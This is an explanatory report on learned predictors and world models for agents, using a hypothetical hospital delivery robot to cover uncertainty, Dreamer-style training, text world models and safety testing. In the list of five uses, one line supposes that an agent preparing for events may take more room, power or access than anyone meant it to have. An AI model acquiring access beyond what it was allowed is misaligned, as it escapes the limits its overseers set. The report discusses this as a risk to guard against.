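# How agents use learned predictions: detecting anomalies, forecasting the effects of actions, modelling the world, anticipating events and preparing for them

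## What a learned predictor is and what an agent can do with it

A learned predictor is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next event. It gets those probabilities from recorded experience, whereas older programs relied on rules written by engineers. An agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. An agent with a predictor can notice when something unusual happens, predict the effects of its next action, and prepare for likely events. Much of the research comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

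A hypothetical delivery robot carries medicines and samples between a hospital's pharmacy, laboratory and wards, making 200 trips a day. Once a second, it predicts what will happen in the next second, then goes on, slows down or waits. All figures about the robot are invented.

### States, observations, actions, policies and rewards

The state is the situation at a given moment, in as much detail as matters for what happens next. For the robot, that includes its position and speed, its battery, the people and trolleys in the corridor, and whether the lift is working. The robot never has all of this information. It has only an observation, which consists of the current readings from its cameras and laser scanner. For example, a porter behind the next corner is part of the state even though the sensors can't detect him yet.

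An action is anything the agent can choose to do, and here it has three choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the interaction between agent and world as a loop. The agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The new state produces a new observation, which the agent adds to its history before it acts again. The history soon grows long, so many agents compress it into a latent state, an internal summary from which they predict.

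The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. It can be a single line of code or a large neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of selecting one. At each step, the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. People have to design the reward, and Zhu considers this a separate engineering problem, since a robot's reward might combine success, time, energy and safety.

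### The predictor

The standard way to write a predictor for such an agent is

p(next state | current state, action)

The p means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". The predictor forecasts what is to the left of the bar, taking what is to the right as known. For each pair of a current state and an action, it gives a probability for every possible outcome, and these probabilities add up to one.

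Suppose a trolley blocks half the corridor and a porter is standing next to it. One second later, the robot's predictor gives these chances:

| Action | Way clear | Still blocked, robot at a safe distance | Still blocked, robot within half a metre of the porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Slow down | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Wait | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The "way clear" column is the same in every row, because in this example the porter moves the trolley or leaves it there whatever the robot does. Forecasting that column is like forecasting the weather: the forecaster's plans for the afternoon have no effect on the rain, and a camera on the ceiling could learn the 0.60 without ever moving anything. The last column is different. It depends on the robot's own choice, and only a predictor that takes the action as an input can supply it. Zhu draws the same line between passive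 predictive models, which learn how things usually unfold, and action-conditioned ones, which learn how the world responds. (Real porters do react to robots, so in a real hospital the first column would vary a little too.)

The robot can also feed a predicted state back into the predictor with another action and get a forecast for the second after that. A chain of these predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon. A world model is a predictor that takes the agent's action as an input and can produce rollouts. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the term the same core meaning and proposes judging a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.

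To choose an action, the robot needs a reward as well as these predictions. Say the hospital sets −1 for a second of waiting, −0.5 for a second of slowing down, and −50 for ending up within half a metre of a person. Going on then has an expected reward of 0.10 × −50 = −5, slowing down has −0.5 + 0.03 × −50 = −2, and waiting has −1 + 0.01 × −50 = −1.5, so a policy that picks the action with the highest expected reward waits. If the hospital lowers the penalty for closeness from 50 to 10 and keeps the same predictor, the expected rewards become −1.0, −0.8 and −1.1, and the same policy slows down instead.

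Those sums cover only the next second. A value estimate covers the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a certain policy. An empty stretch of corridor earns no reward, but it can have a high value because it leads to the ward. A value estimate is a kind of prediction, but it predicts a single number and holds only for one reward and one policy. A large part of the reason for having a predictor is that it stays as accurate as before when the hospital changes the penalty, while the robot's old value estimates become wrong.

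These roles need not be separate pieces of software. Zhu points out that a single joint model of actions and observations contains a policy, which predicts the next action from the history; a forward model, which predicts what follows an action; and an inverse model, which infers the action that led from one observation to another. A language model trained on text that describes events and their consequences may partly learn all three.

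Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, did build them as separate parts, each with its own learning process, and measured what the world model added. All his tests used worlds small enough to store in a table. In one, a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, the system received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. After each real step, it took a number of imagined steps in its learned world model and learned from them in the same way. With 100 imagined steps per real step, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, it learned about one more square per trip, working back from the goal, and took far longer. But a world model doesn't by itself protect an agent from change. When Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, this system collected almost no further reward, while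 two variants of a different design found the new path.

Sutton called this family of designs Dyna, and his summary in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) already allowed for planning with world models that are often incorrect. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from there. Schmidhuber had also described a controller with an added module that learned to predict future inputs. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation it had learned. The Dreamer systems extended that to many kinds of task, and DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play without access to the rules, by predicting only what planning needs. Large models trained on video followed, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 and DeepMind's Genie. By June 2026 people were founding companies around world models, as ABC News reported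 in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Yann LeCun had left Meta to start one, and Fei-Fei Li, who runs another, called "world model" one of the field's most overloaded terms. LeCun defines it narrowly, as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A good predictor for a fair die gives each face a probability of one sixth, and a million more rolls won't change that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a die. A robot entering a room for the first time doesn't know where the furniture is or whether the floor is slippery. The furniture's placement isn't random, though, and the robot could resolve most of its uncertainty by looking around slowly. This is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty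 in Machine Learning* (2019) lays out the usual account, in which an agent could reduce its epistemic uncertainty by learning more, but not its aleatoric uncertainty.

If a robot gives a 0.5 chance that a porter will turn left, it may mean that the porter turns left half the time, or that the robot has no information about porters. The difference may not matter if the robot must act at once, but it matters a good deal when an agent has other options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that a language-model agent ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and look up a fact it lacks or hand the question on. Similarly, the robot should always leave plenty of room around a porter who is as likely to turn one way as the other, but in an unfamiliar room it should move slowly on its first visit.

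The line between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) is less firm than the names suggest. A coin toss counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact motion could predict the result better than chance, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the split only has a clear meaning within a given model. Researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) notes that if two candidate models are each certain but predict opposite outcomes, epistemic uncertainty is high when measured by disagreement, and close to zero when measured by how many models remain plausible.

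*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It constructs a case where the uncertainty stays at that of a fair coin flip however much data the agent gathers in normal use, then vanishes after one observation of a different kind. Similarly, a hospital robot could pass a locked storeroom ten thousand times without learning anything about its contents, when one look inside would be enough. Collecting more data is therefore poor advice unless it is clear which data would help.

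### Agents that react and agents that anticipate

Many useful machines make no predictions. A reactive agent chooses its action directly from what it senses now, whereas an anticipatory agent also uses a forecast to choose. A delivery robot that stops when anything is within a metre, and otherwise keeps going, is reactive, yet it would deliver most of its parcels.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued for building robots with no central model of the world. His robots consisted of independent units working in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, and they ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot doesn't need to store a copy of a corridor when its sensors can show it the corridor as it is now. Accurate models of real systems are also hard to learn, and a model's errors limit any agent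 that plans with it. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, reports the further worry that a realistic model may be far too complex to search before the agent has to decide, and he accepts that not every AI system needs to anticipate.

The rule fails when the right action depends on something the sensors can't show yet. Suppose a corridor is too narrow for the robot and a bed to pass each other, and a patient's bed is coming down in the lift. The corridor looks empty, so the reactive robot drives in and then has to back out when the bed arrives. Someone could add a rule to stay out while the lift light is on, and the robot would still be reactive by design. But the new rule works only because a bed tends to arrive after the light comes on, so the policy now relies on a prediction even though nobody built a predictor.

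Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned that observation into a theorem. Their agent is competent at goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence: it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They give it a series of either-or goals. Each choice shows which branch the agent's policy treats as more likely to succeed, and from enough choices they can work out the probabilities p with which the world moves from state to state. The error in each recovered probability is at most

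√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a true probability of 0.10 can be recovered to within about 0.045, and one of 0.01 to within about 0.015. The second error is larger than the probability itself, so a very capable agent may still have learned almost nothing about rare events. In a hospital, rare events are often the ones that matter. The same paper proves that nothing useful about the world can be recovered from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

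The proof assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely and whose rules stay fixed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of complete observation and also covers agents that choose partly at random. The theorem gives reason to doubt that an agent could handle many long tasks well without knowing how its world behaves, though it doesn't apply to a machine with one simple task. Neither result refutes Brooks on how to build a robot, because the theorem concerns what information a policy contains and would hold even for an agent with no separate model in its code. Designers can still choose whether to put that knowledge in a separate predictor, where engineers can test it and the agent can consult it, or leave it mixed into the policy.

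### Five uses

A separate predictor can serve an agent in five ways, and each has its own way of going wrong.

- Anomaly detection compares each forecast with what the robot then senses, so that a flooded corridor stands out even though nobody put floods on a list, but harmless oddities also set it off and a danger that looks routine does not.
- Action modelling forecasts what going on, slowing down or waiting would each lead to (Zhu uses "action model" for the policy, which is a different thing), and it can miss effects that the robot's objective doesn't count.
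- World modelling chains forecasts into rollouts so that the robot can compare whole routes before it sets off, though errors build up along the chain and a planner tends to favour the routes that the model is wrong about.
- Anticipation forecasts events that the robot doesn't control, such as the rush at visiting time, early enough to change what it does, and it fails when the forecast arrives too late or when acting on the forecast changes the event.
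- Preparation puts the robot in a better position before an expected event, for instance by charging ahead of the evening round, at a cost that is wasted if the event never comes and with the risk that it takes more room, power or access than anyone meant it to have.

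## Building the world model

Engineers build a world model by recording what happens when the agent acts, compressing the recordings into latent states, and training a network to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. They then feed the network's predictions back into it to predict further ahead.

### Recording and compressing experience

A world model is trained on transitions, each of which records a single step: the observation, the action the agent took, the reward, the next observation and whether the task ended there. If the hospital robot's 200 daily trips last five minutes each and it records one transition per second, it collects 60,000 a day. These are stored in a replay buffer, from which the training program draws random stretches of past experience.

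The variety of the training data matters more than the amount. Suppose that, under its first policy, the robot always waits when a trolley is in its way. The buffer then contains only examples of waiting next to trolleys, so the model has to extrapolate from other situations to forecast what would happen if the robot kept going. The obvious fix is to have the robot occasionally try other actions, but this is much riskier in a corridor full of patients than in a simulator.

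The encoder then turns the history of observations and actions into a latent state. A camera image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers, most of them describing floor tiles and wall paint, while a latent state might contain a few hundred. A single image also leaves out things the agent has just seen, such as a porter who has walked behind a pillar. The Dreamer world models deal with both problems by giving the latent state two parts. One part carries memory from step to step, and the other is a random variable that describes the present moment. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the encoder infers the second part from the new image and the memory together. Two identical images of an empty corridor can therefore give different latent states if someone has just walked out of view in one of them.

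### A training loss, term by term

Besides the encoder and the transition network, a Dreamer model has a decoder that redraws the observation from the latent state. It also has two small networks, which *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls heads, for predicting the reward and whether the task continues. All these parts learn together by lowering one number, the loss. In the versions up to DreamerV3, the loss for one time step has this basic form:

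loss = −ln p(o | s) − ln p(r | s) − ln p(c | s) + β × KL(q ‖ p̂)

Here, s is the latent state, o the observation, r the reward, and c whether the task continues. Each of the first three terms is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. The observation term trains the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the whole image, whether or not it is relevant to the reward.

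The last term trains the transition network. Before the new image arrives, that network gives a distribution p̂ over the next latent state. The encoder then uses the image to give a better-informed distribution q. The KL divergence measures the gap between them by summing q × ln(q / p̂) over all possible states, and β sets the term's weight. For example, suppose the latent state records only whether the lift door is open. If the transition network gave "open" a probability of 0.6 and the encoder gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the transition network had given it 0.1, a worse prediction, the divergence would have been about 1.76.

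Training can close this gap by teaching the transition network to predict the door or by making the encoder stop recording it. The second removes the error only by leaving the door out of the latent state, so DreamerV3 discourages it with KL balancing, which mainly adjusts the transition network rather than the encoder. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists KL balancing among the choices that keep DreamerV3's training stable, along with symlog targets, which shrink large numbers far more than small ones. On that scale, the hospital's penalties of −50 and −0.5 become −3.9 and −0.4, so one near miss doesn't outweigh thousands of ordinary seconds.

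*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, tested which parts of the training signal matter. One set of runs stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state, and another stopped the reconstruction of observations from doing so. Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction. This is useful when recordings are plentiful and rewards are rare, because the model can learn from every recorded image, even if nothing in it earned a reward.

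### Running it forward

A rollout needs camera input only for the first latent state, which the encoder produces. The program then samples each new state from the transition network's distribution, and the reward head predicts its reward. The program doesn't have to decode the states into images, so long rollouts take little compute.

*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) identifies a drawback in Dreamer, which follows only one sampled state through each imagined trajectory. The paper tests a particle filter, which tracks several competing guesses at once. If a porter is equally likely to turn left or right, keeping two separate guesses is useful because their average would wrongly predict that he walks straight at the robot.

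The bigger problem is that errors compound. Suppose each prediction of the robot's position adds 1 cm of new error, and the existing error grows by a tenth at every step because the model predicts from a slightly wrong position and a small mistake in direction carries the robot further off. After n steps the total error is 10 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) cm. The table compares this with a case where old errors stay the same size and one where they shrink by a tenth at every step, as they might for a robot that steers back towards a line on the floor.

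| Steps | Old error unchanged | Old error × 1.1 | Old error × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cm | 15.9 cm | 6.5 cm |
| 20 | 20 cm | 57.3 cm | 8.8 cm |
| 30 | 30 cm | 164.5 cm | 9.6 cm |

So the same new error of 1 cm a step adds up to about 165 cm after half a minute in one case and less than 10 cm in another. In the middle case, the total error passes the hospital's half-metre limit around people at the 19th step, and from then on the model's predictions are too inaccurate to distinguish a safe pass from an unsafe one. Halving the new error to 0.5 cm a step delays that point only to the 26th step. In real models the multiplier varies, and may be well above 1 near a doorway and below 1 in an open hall.

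There are two ways to limit accumulated prediction error. The first is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, a method that trains policies partly on imagined data, does this to limit the effect of model errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the systems that manage such errors. The second is to take a fresh observation, which replaces the accumulated error with whatever error the sensors and encoder introduce.

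### Estimating what the model doesn't know

The distribution predicted by a single transition network mostly describes randomness in the world. It may not indicate whether the network was trained on similar situations. To estimate this epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train an ensemble of several networks on the same task, each with different random starting weights and a different random sample of the recordings. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but each extrapolates differently where data are lacking.

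Suppose five networks predict how far the robot will roll in the next second, and each gives its forecast a standard deviation of 2 cm. On a familiar dry floor, the five forecasts are 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50 cm. On a freshly mopped floor, they are 50, 62, 41, 70 and 47 cm. The total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their forecasts. On the dry floor it is 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 cm², a standard deviation of 2.1 cm. On the wet floor it is 4 + 110.8 = 114.8 cm², a standard deviation of 10.7 cm. Nearly all of the wet-floor variance comes from disagreement between the networks, which the robot could reduce by carefully collecting experience on wet floors.

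PETS, an early system of this kind, sends imagined trajectories through an ensemble, and Wang and colleagues credit it with making uncertainty an essential part of planning. When a plan's trajectories stay close together, the networks agree about its outcome, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Five networks with the same design, trained on the same dry-floor recordings, could all predict 50 cm on a wet floor, and the ensemble's confidence would be high even though no data support the forecast. Using an ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training, which matters a lot for the largest models.

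### What the model should predict

Zhu notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. Designers have differed widely in which aspects they keep.

Dreamer models keep the information that helps reconstruct the observation. The newer Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters: 400 million in a tokenizer that turns video frames into compact codes, and 1.6 billion in a dynamics model that predicts what follows. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, practising only inside its world model. It substantially outperformed OpenAI's earlier VPT agent with a hundredth of the data. This approach would appeal to hospitals because a robot could practise without contact with patients, but there is far more recorded Minecraft play than any hospital has recorded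 deliveries, and failed attempts in the game harm nobody.

MuZero learns to predict only the quantities that its search through possible moves needs, which are the reward, the value of a state and the policy's likely choice. It doesn't have to reconstruct its observations, so its latent state can omit details such as the pattern of the floor tiles, and the model can use all its capacity for the task. TD-MPC2, a later system that also trains its latent state on value estimates, performs 104 tasks with a single agent of 317 million parameters, according to *Agentic World Modeling*. But these latent states are fitted to the rewards used in training, so they may lack information that a new reward depends on.

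A third approach predicts learned features of an image, which are numbers that summarise its content, rather than pixels or rewards. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned its features from over a million hours of video by filling in hidden parts of clips. Zidan and colleagues report that the version that takes actions as an input then needed less than 62 hours of robot video. This is a strong argument for the approach, since video is plentiful and robot experience is scarce. *RoboJEPA* (2026) freezes the V-JEPA encoder and scales up only the part that predicts how an action changes the features. To plan, it compares the predicted features with those of a picture of the goal. Freezing the encoder also prevents a failure in which an encoder and a predictor that only had to agree with each other could both output a constant. Researchers have also revised the encoder, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2.1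 for features that describe an image in finer detail. However, *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) stresses that V-JEPA 2's forecasts have no explicit physics, so the design doesn't rule out a forecast in which a gripper passes through a table.

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict the video itself. Genie 4, which the company announced on 27 October 2026, generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves through it. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* puts its limit for a consistent scene at two minutes, twice that of Genie 3, and adds that details can still drift. In late 2024 the stated limit for Genie 2 was 60 seconds, and Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) found that most of the company's examples ran for only 10 to 20 seconds. People can watch a video forecast and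 spot an absurd one, but a convincing scene isn't necessarily a likely one. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that a Gemini model monitors and steers the scene between the user's inputs to keep it cohesive. This steering suits a game, but a robot needs to predict what would happen without it.

The state can also be a program or a piece of text. WorldCoder, a language-model agent cited in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), writes its world model as code and builds it up by interacting with the environment. An engineer can read the rules and test them one by one. It is easy to code a rule such as "the lift door opens after someone presses the button", but hard to code how a crowd moves at visiting time.

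### Language models as text world models

A language model already predicts the next word, and with the right training text it can predict an environment's next state. For example, given a description of a kitchen with a closed drawer and the action "open the drawer", the model has to write what the player finds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this in five text environments. For four of them, they recorded GPT-4o acting, with 40,000 runs in each of three environments and 70,000 in the fourth. For the fifth, they used an existing set of 160,000 examples. They kept both failed and successful runs. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models to predict each response of the environment from the history and the latest action.

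A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task had succeeded. The table gives these scores for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and for the best of seven larger models that had only three examples in their prompts. The last column is for whole rollouts, in which an agent acts inside the world model and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replay by the agent's usual success rate in that environment.

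| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Rollout consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The other fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored almost the same, with 99.7% in ALFWorld and 70.5% in TextWorld. The seven prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might get closer to these scores without fine-tuning.

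The near-perfect figure for ALFWorld calls for some caution because the world model received a full description of the starting state there, as it did in SciWorld. That description can include things the player can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In TextWorld, the model received no such description. A hospital robot also has to work without one, since it isn't told who is behind each door.

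The 70.6% understates the world model's accuracy, however. Li and colleagues call the TextWorld score a lower bound, because several wordings can describe the same state and exact matching accepts only one. If every mismatch were a real error that ruined the rest of the rollout, only 3% of ten-step rollouts would be free of errors (0.706^10), but the replayed actions succeeded 92% as often as the agents normally did. That average obscures a weaker result. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game it played inside the Qwen world model, but the same moves won only 69% of the time in the real game.

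WebShop had the worst results of the four because a shop's search results are so varied that the model couldn't make up realistic ones. Starting the rollouts with real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency from 56% to nearly 100%. More data also helped, up to a point that depended on the environment. Scores stopped improving after about 20,000 runs in the three rule-based worlds and about 70,000 in WebShop, while the tool-calling scores were still rising at 160,000.

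The study also tested the effect of training on recordings of only one kind of behaviour. A SciWorld model that learned only from 4,000 GPT-4o runs gave a consistency of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that takes stranger actions. With 1,000 runs from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, that rose to 0.81. However, consistency for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though it was one of the four. For the robot, this means recording trips by clumsy policies as well as good ones, because the planner will use the world model to forecast the effects of many clumsy actions. Separate tests are needed to find out whether better forecasts then improve the robot's behaviour.

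### Getting a world model out of an agent

Engineers who already have a capable agent may not need to train a world model. They can use the either-or goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues to extract one from the agent's policy.

Suppose engineers want the probability that the lift door opens within a second of the robot pressing the button. They give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open promptly at most k times in 100 separate presses. Or it can turn right first, and then the door must open promptly more than k times in 100. The robot can't control the door, so its first turn shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. A competent robot turns right when k is 0 and left when k is 100. If it switches at k = 30, the probability is about 0.30. The engineers repeat this for every state, action and outcome.

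The recipe works only if the robot can always come back for another press, so the theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other. This assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a fall down the stairs that prevents the robot from making 99 more attempts, yet a safety engineer would want to ask about such falls. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent would.

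Another objection is that the theorem requires too much of the agent. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, and no real agent is good at all of them. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small subset, and the 2026 extension needs only goals with two alternative sequences each. They also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but a world of 20 states is tiny, and it's an open question whether the method would work in a setting as complex as a hospital.

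The theorem also proves less than the paper's title may suggest. The paper states that the theorem doesn't prove the agent uses the recovered model to plan. The recovered probabilities also don't establish what causes what. If the lift's light and door always change in the same second, the probabilities are equally consistent with the light triggering the door and the door triggering the light. The robot can reach its goals in this hospital without knowing which is right, but it would need to know in another building where the light is broken.

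### What the latent state leaves out

The theorem takes the list of states as given, but a real robot's encoder has to make its own, which creates the main safety problem in building a world model. A latent state is sufficient for the task if it predicts future rewards as well as the full history would, and sufficient for safety if it predicts harm as well as the full history would. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know in order to choose a safe action.

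Suppose one corridor in a hundred has an oxygen tube lying across the floor, leading to a patient's bed. The robot can roll over the tube without slowing down, and the hospital's reward doesn't depend on tubes. A model like MuZero, which keeps only what affects reward, therefore gives corridors with and without a tube the same latent state. After an incident, the hospital adds a penalty of −50 for rolling over a tube, and engineers retrain only the part of the model that predicts rewards. Because that part receives the same latent state for both kinds of corridor, the best it can do is predict the average penalty, 0.01 × −50 = −0.5, for every corridor. Waiting has a reward of −1 a second, so the robot goes on every time, even when the tube is in full view of its camera and the actual penalty is −50.

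So a separate predictor stays useful after the penalty changes only if its latent state retains the facts the new penalty depends on. An ensemble won't reveal a missing fact either if its networks share an encoder, because the encoder gives them all the same input for both corridors.

Models that redraw the image are less likely to lose the tube, but they still can. If the tube covers 80 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or about half a percent, the encoder can drop it with almost no increase in the loss. *Agentic World Modeling* mentions DIAMOND, which generates its next frame by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to preserve visual details that smaller latent states may omit. Even a model that keeps the tube in the picture may wrongly forecast what happens to the patient when a wheel presses on it. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that realistic video can conceal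 errors of cause and physics.

A more direct remedy is to train the model to predict harm too. The same survey's definition of a world model includes a safety cost alongside the reward, which would add the term −ln p(safety cost | s) to the loss above. Training would then favour an encoder that keeps information about the tube. But someone has to anticipate tubes as a hazard and label enough recordings that contain them, which is slow when they appear in only one corridor in a hundred. For hazards nobody anticipated, the robot needs a check that reads the camera and laser scanner directly, because planning in the latent state cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

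## Testing whether the predictions are good enough to act on

Engineers usually score a world model by its average error on recordings kept out of training. This average doesn't reflect how much each error affects what the agent does. If the hospital robot's model predicts a pale green wall where the real one is cream, thousands of pixels are wrong, but the robot drives exactly as it would have anyway. A forecast that leaves out a nurse's sleeve in the gap of a half-open door gets perhaps forty pixels wrong, so its average error is far lower, but it leads the robot to pass the door at full speed.

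The problem extends beyond images. Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Safe World Models*, cite evidence that a model can get better at predicting the next state without improving the controller that relies on it.

### Errors that change a decision

Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a comparison between plans that matters for safety, such as which plans are allowed, which is safest or which one the robot picks. Their test compares two models:

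DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

M is a reference model and M′ is the model under test. Both start from the same latent state z and evaluate the same set of candidate plans, A. G is the list of safety-relevant comparisons that a model produces for those plans.

Suppose the robot is approaching the half-open door and has three plans. Continuing has no penalty, slowing down for two seconds has a penalty of 1, and waiting for three seconds has a penalty of 3. Coming within half a metre of a person has a penalty of 50, as before.

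| Plan | Chance of a close encounter, M | Expected reward, M | Chance of a close encounter, M′ | Expected reward, M′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 0.06 | −3.0 | 0.03 | −1.5 |
| Slow down | 0.02 | −2.0 | 0.02 | −2.0 |
| Wait | 0.01 | −3.5 | 0.01 | −3.5 |

With M the robot slows down, and with M′ it goes on. The top two plans swap places, so if G is the ranking of the plans, the DCE is 1. M′ differs from M in a single number, and its average error over the three plans is 0.01. If every chance in a model were 0.02 too high, its average error would be twice as large, but its expected rewards would be −4.0, −3.0 and −4.5, so the ranking would stay the same as with M and the DCE would be 0.

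The result depends on what G includes. If G also included the predicted chances, every small difference would count as critical and the test would be useless. Wang and colleagues don't offer the result as a universal safety score, and they want testers to report the planner, the horizon and the actual outcome with it.

A DCE of 1 shows that two models lead to different decisions, but not which decision is right. Determining that requires a trustworthy source for M. Trials with a dummy behind the door would be best, but they are slow and cover few situations. A simulator is faster, but its builders may have overlooked the same things as the model's builders.

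### Four levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence about a world model: its predictions, the plans made with them, the robot's behaviour, and its operation over time. The DCE test examines the plans.

At the model level, engineers could measure hazard recall, which is the share of people actually behind a door or a pillar whom they can still find in the model's latent state. Even 98% recall would be weak evidence that the plans are safe, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, and continuing looks best in exactly those cases where the model has lost the person.

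For planning, Wang and colleagues recommend running the same candidate plans through the world model and through an independent reference. The selection regret is the reference's value for the best plan minus its value for the chosen plan. At the half-open door, M values slowing down at −2 and going on at −3, so a robot that goes on because it uses M′ has a regret of 1. Testers should also count the unsafe plans that the model rated as safe. The survey found no established protocol of this kind in the studies it covers. A robot with zero regret can still hit someone if none of its candidate plans was safe or if its brakes respond later than planned.

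Behaviour is easier to understand, because testers can count collisions and near misses per trip. They also have to count deliveries, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping too often to do its job. Serious events are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If the robot makes 1,000 test trips without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if trips are independent). At 200 trips a day, that would be a collision about every two days.

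Even a long record without failures applies only to the version and conditions tested. Operational evidence covers what happens afterwards, when sensors get dirty and engineers update the model. One measurement is the time from the start of a hazard to the first alarm the robot can act on. An alarm that comes too late for the robot to brake in time still counts as a detection in many scores. Wang and colleagues found little operational evidence, because most studies test a single detector or a single release.

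Good results at a later level don't show that the earlier levels work well either. An emergency brake may prevent every collision in a trial, so that a poor world model goes unnoticed until the brake fails.

### Are the probabilities right?

The planner multiplies probabilities by penalties, so the predictor needs to be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. To test this, engineers group the forecasts by probability and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. Suppose the robot has logged 10,000 forecasts of whether someone will step out of the door ahead.

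| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Times someone stepped out | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 160 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 150 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 128 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |

The average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts, is 0.009. This is the expected calibration error, and less than one percentage point looks excellent. But in the first row people stepped out twice as often as forecast, and that is the row in which the robot feels free to go at full speed. (It takes a lot of data to see this. With 100 forecasts in the row instead of 8,000, two people instead of one would have meant nothing.)

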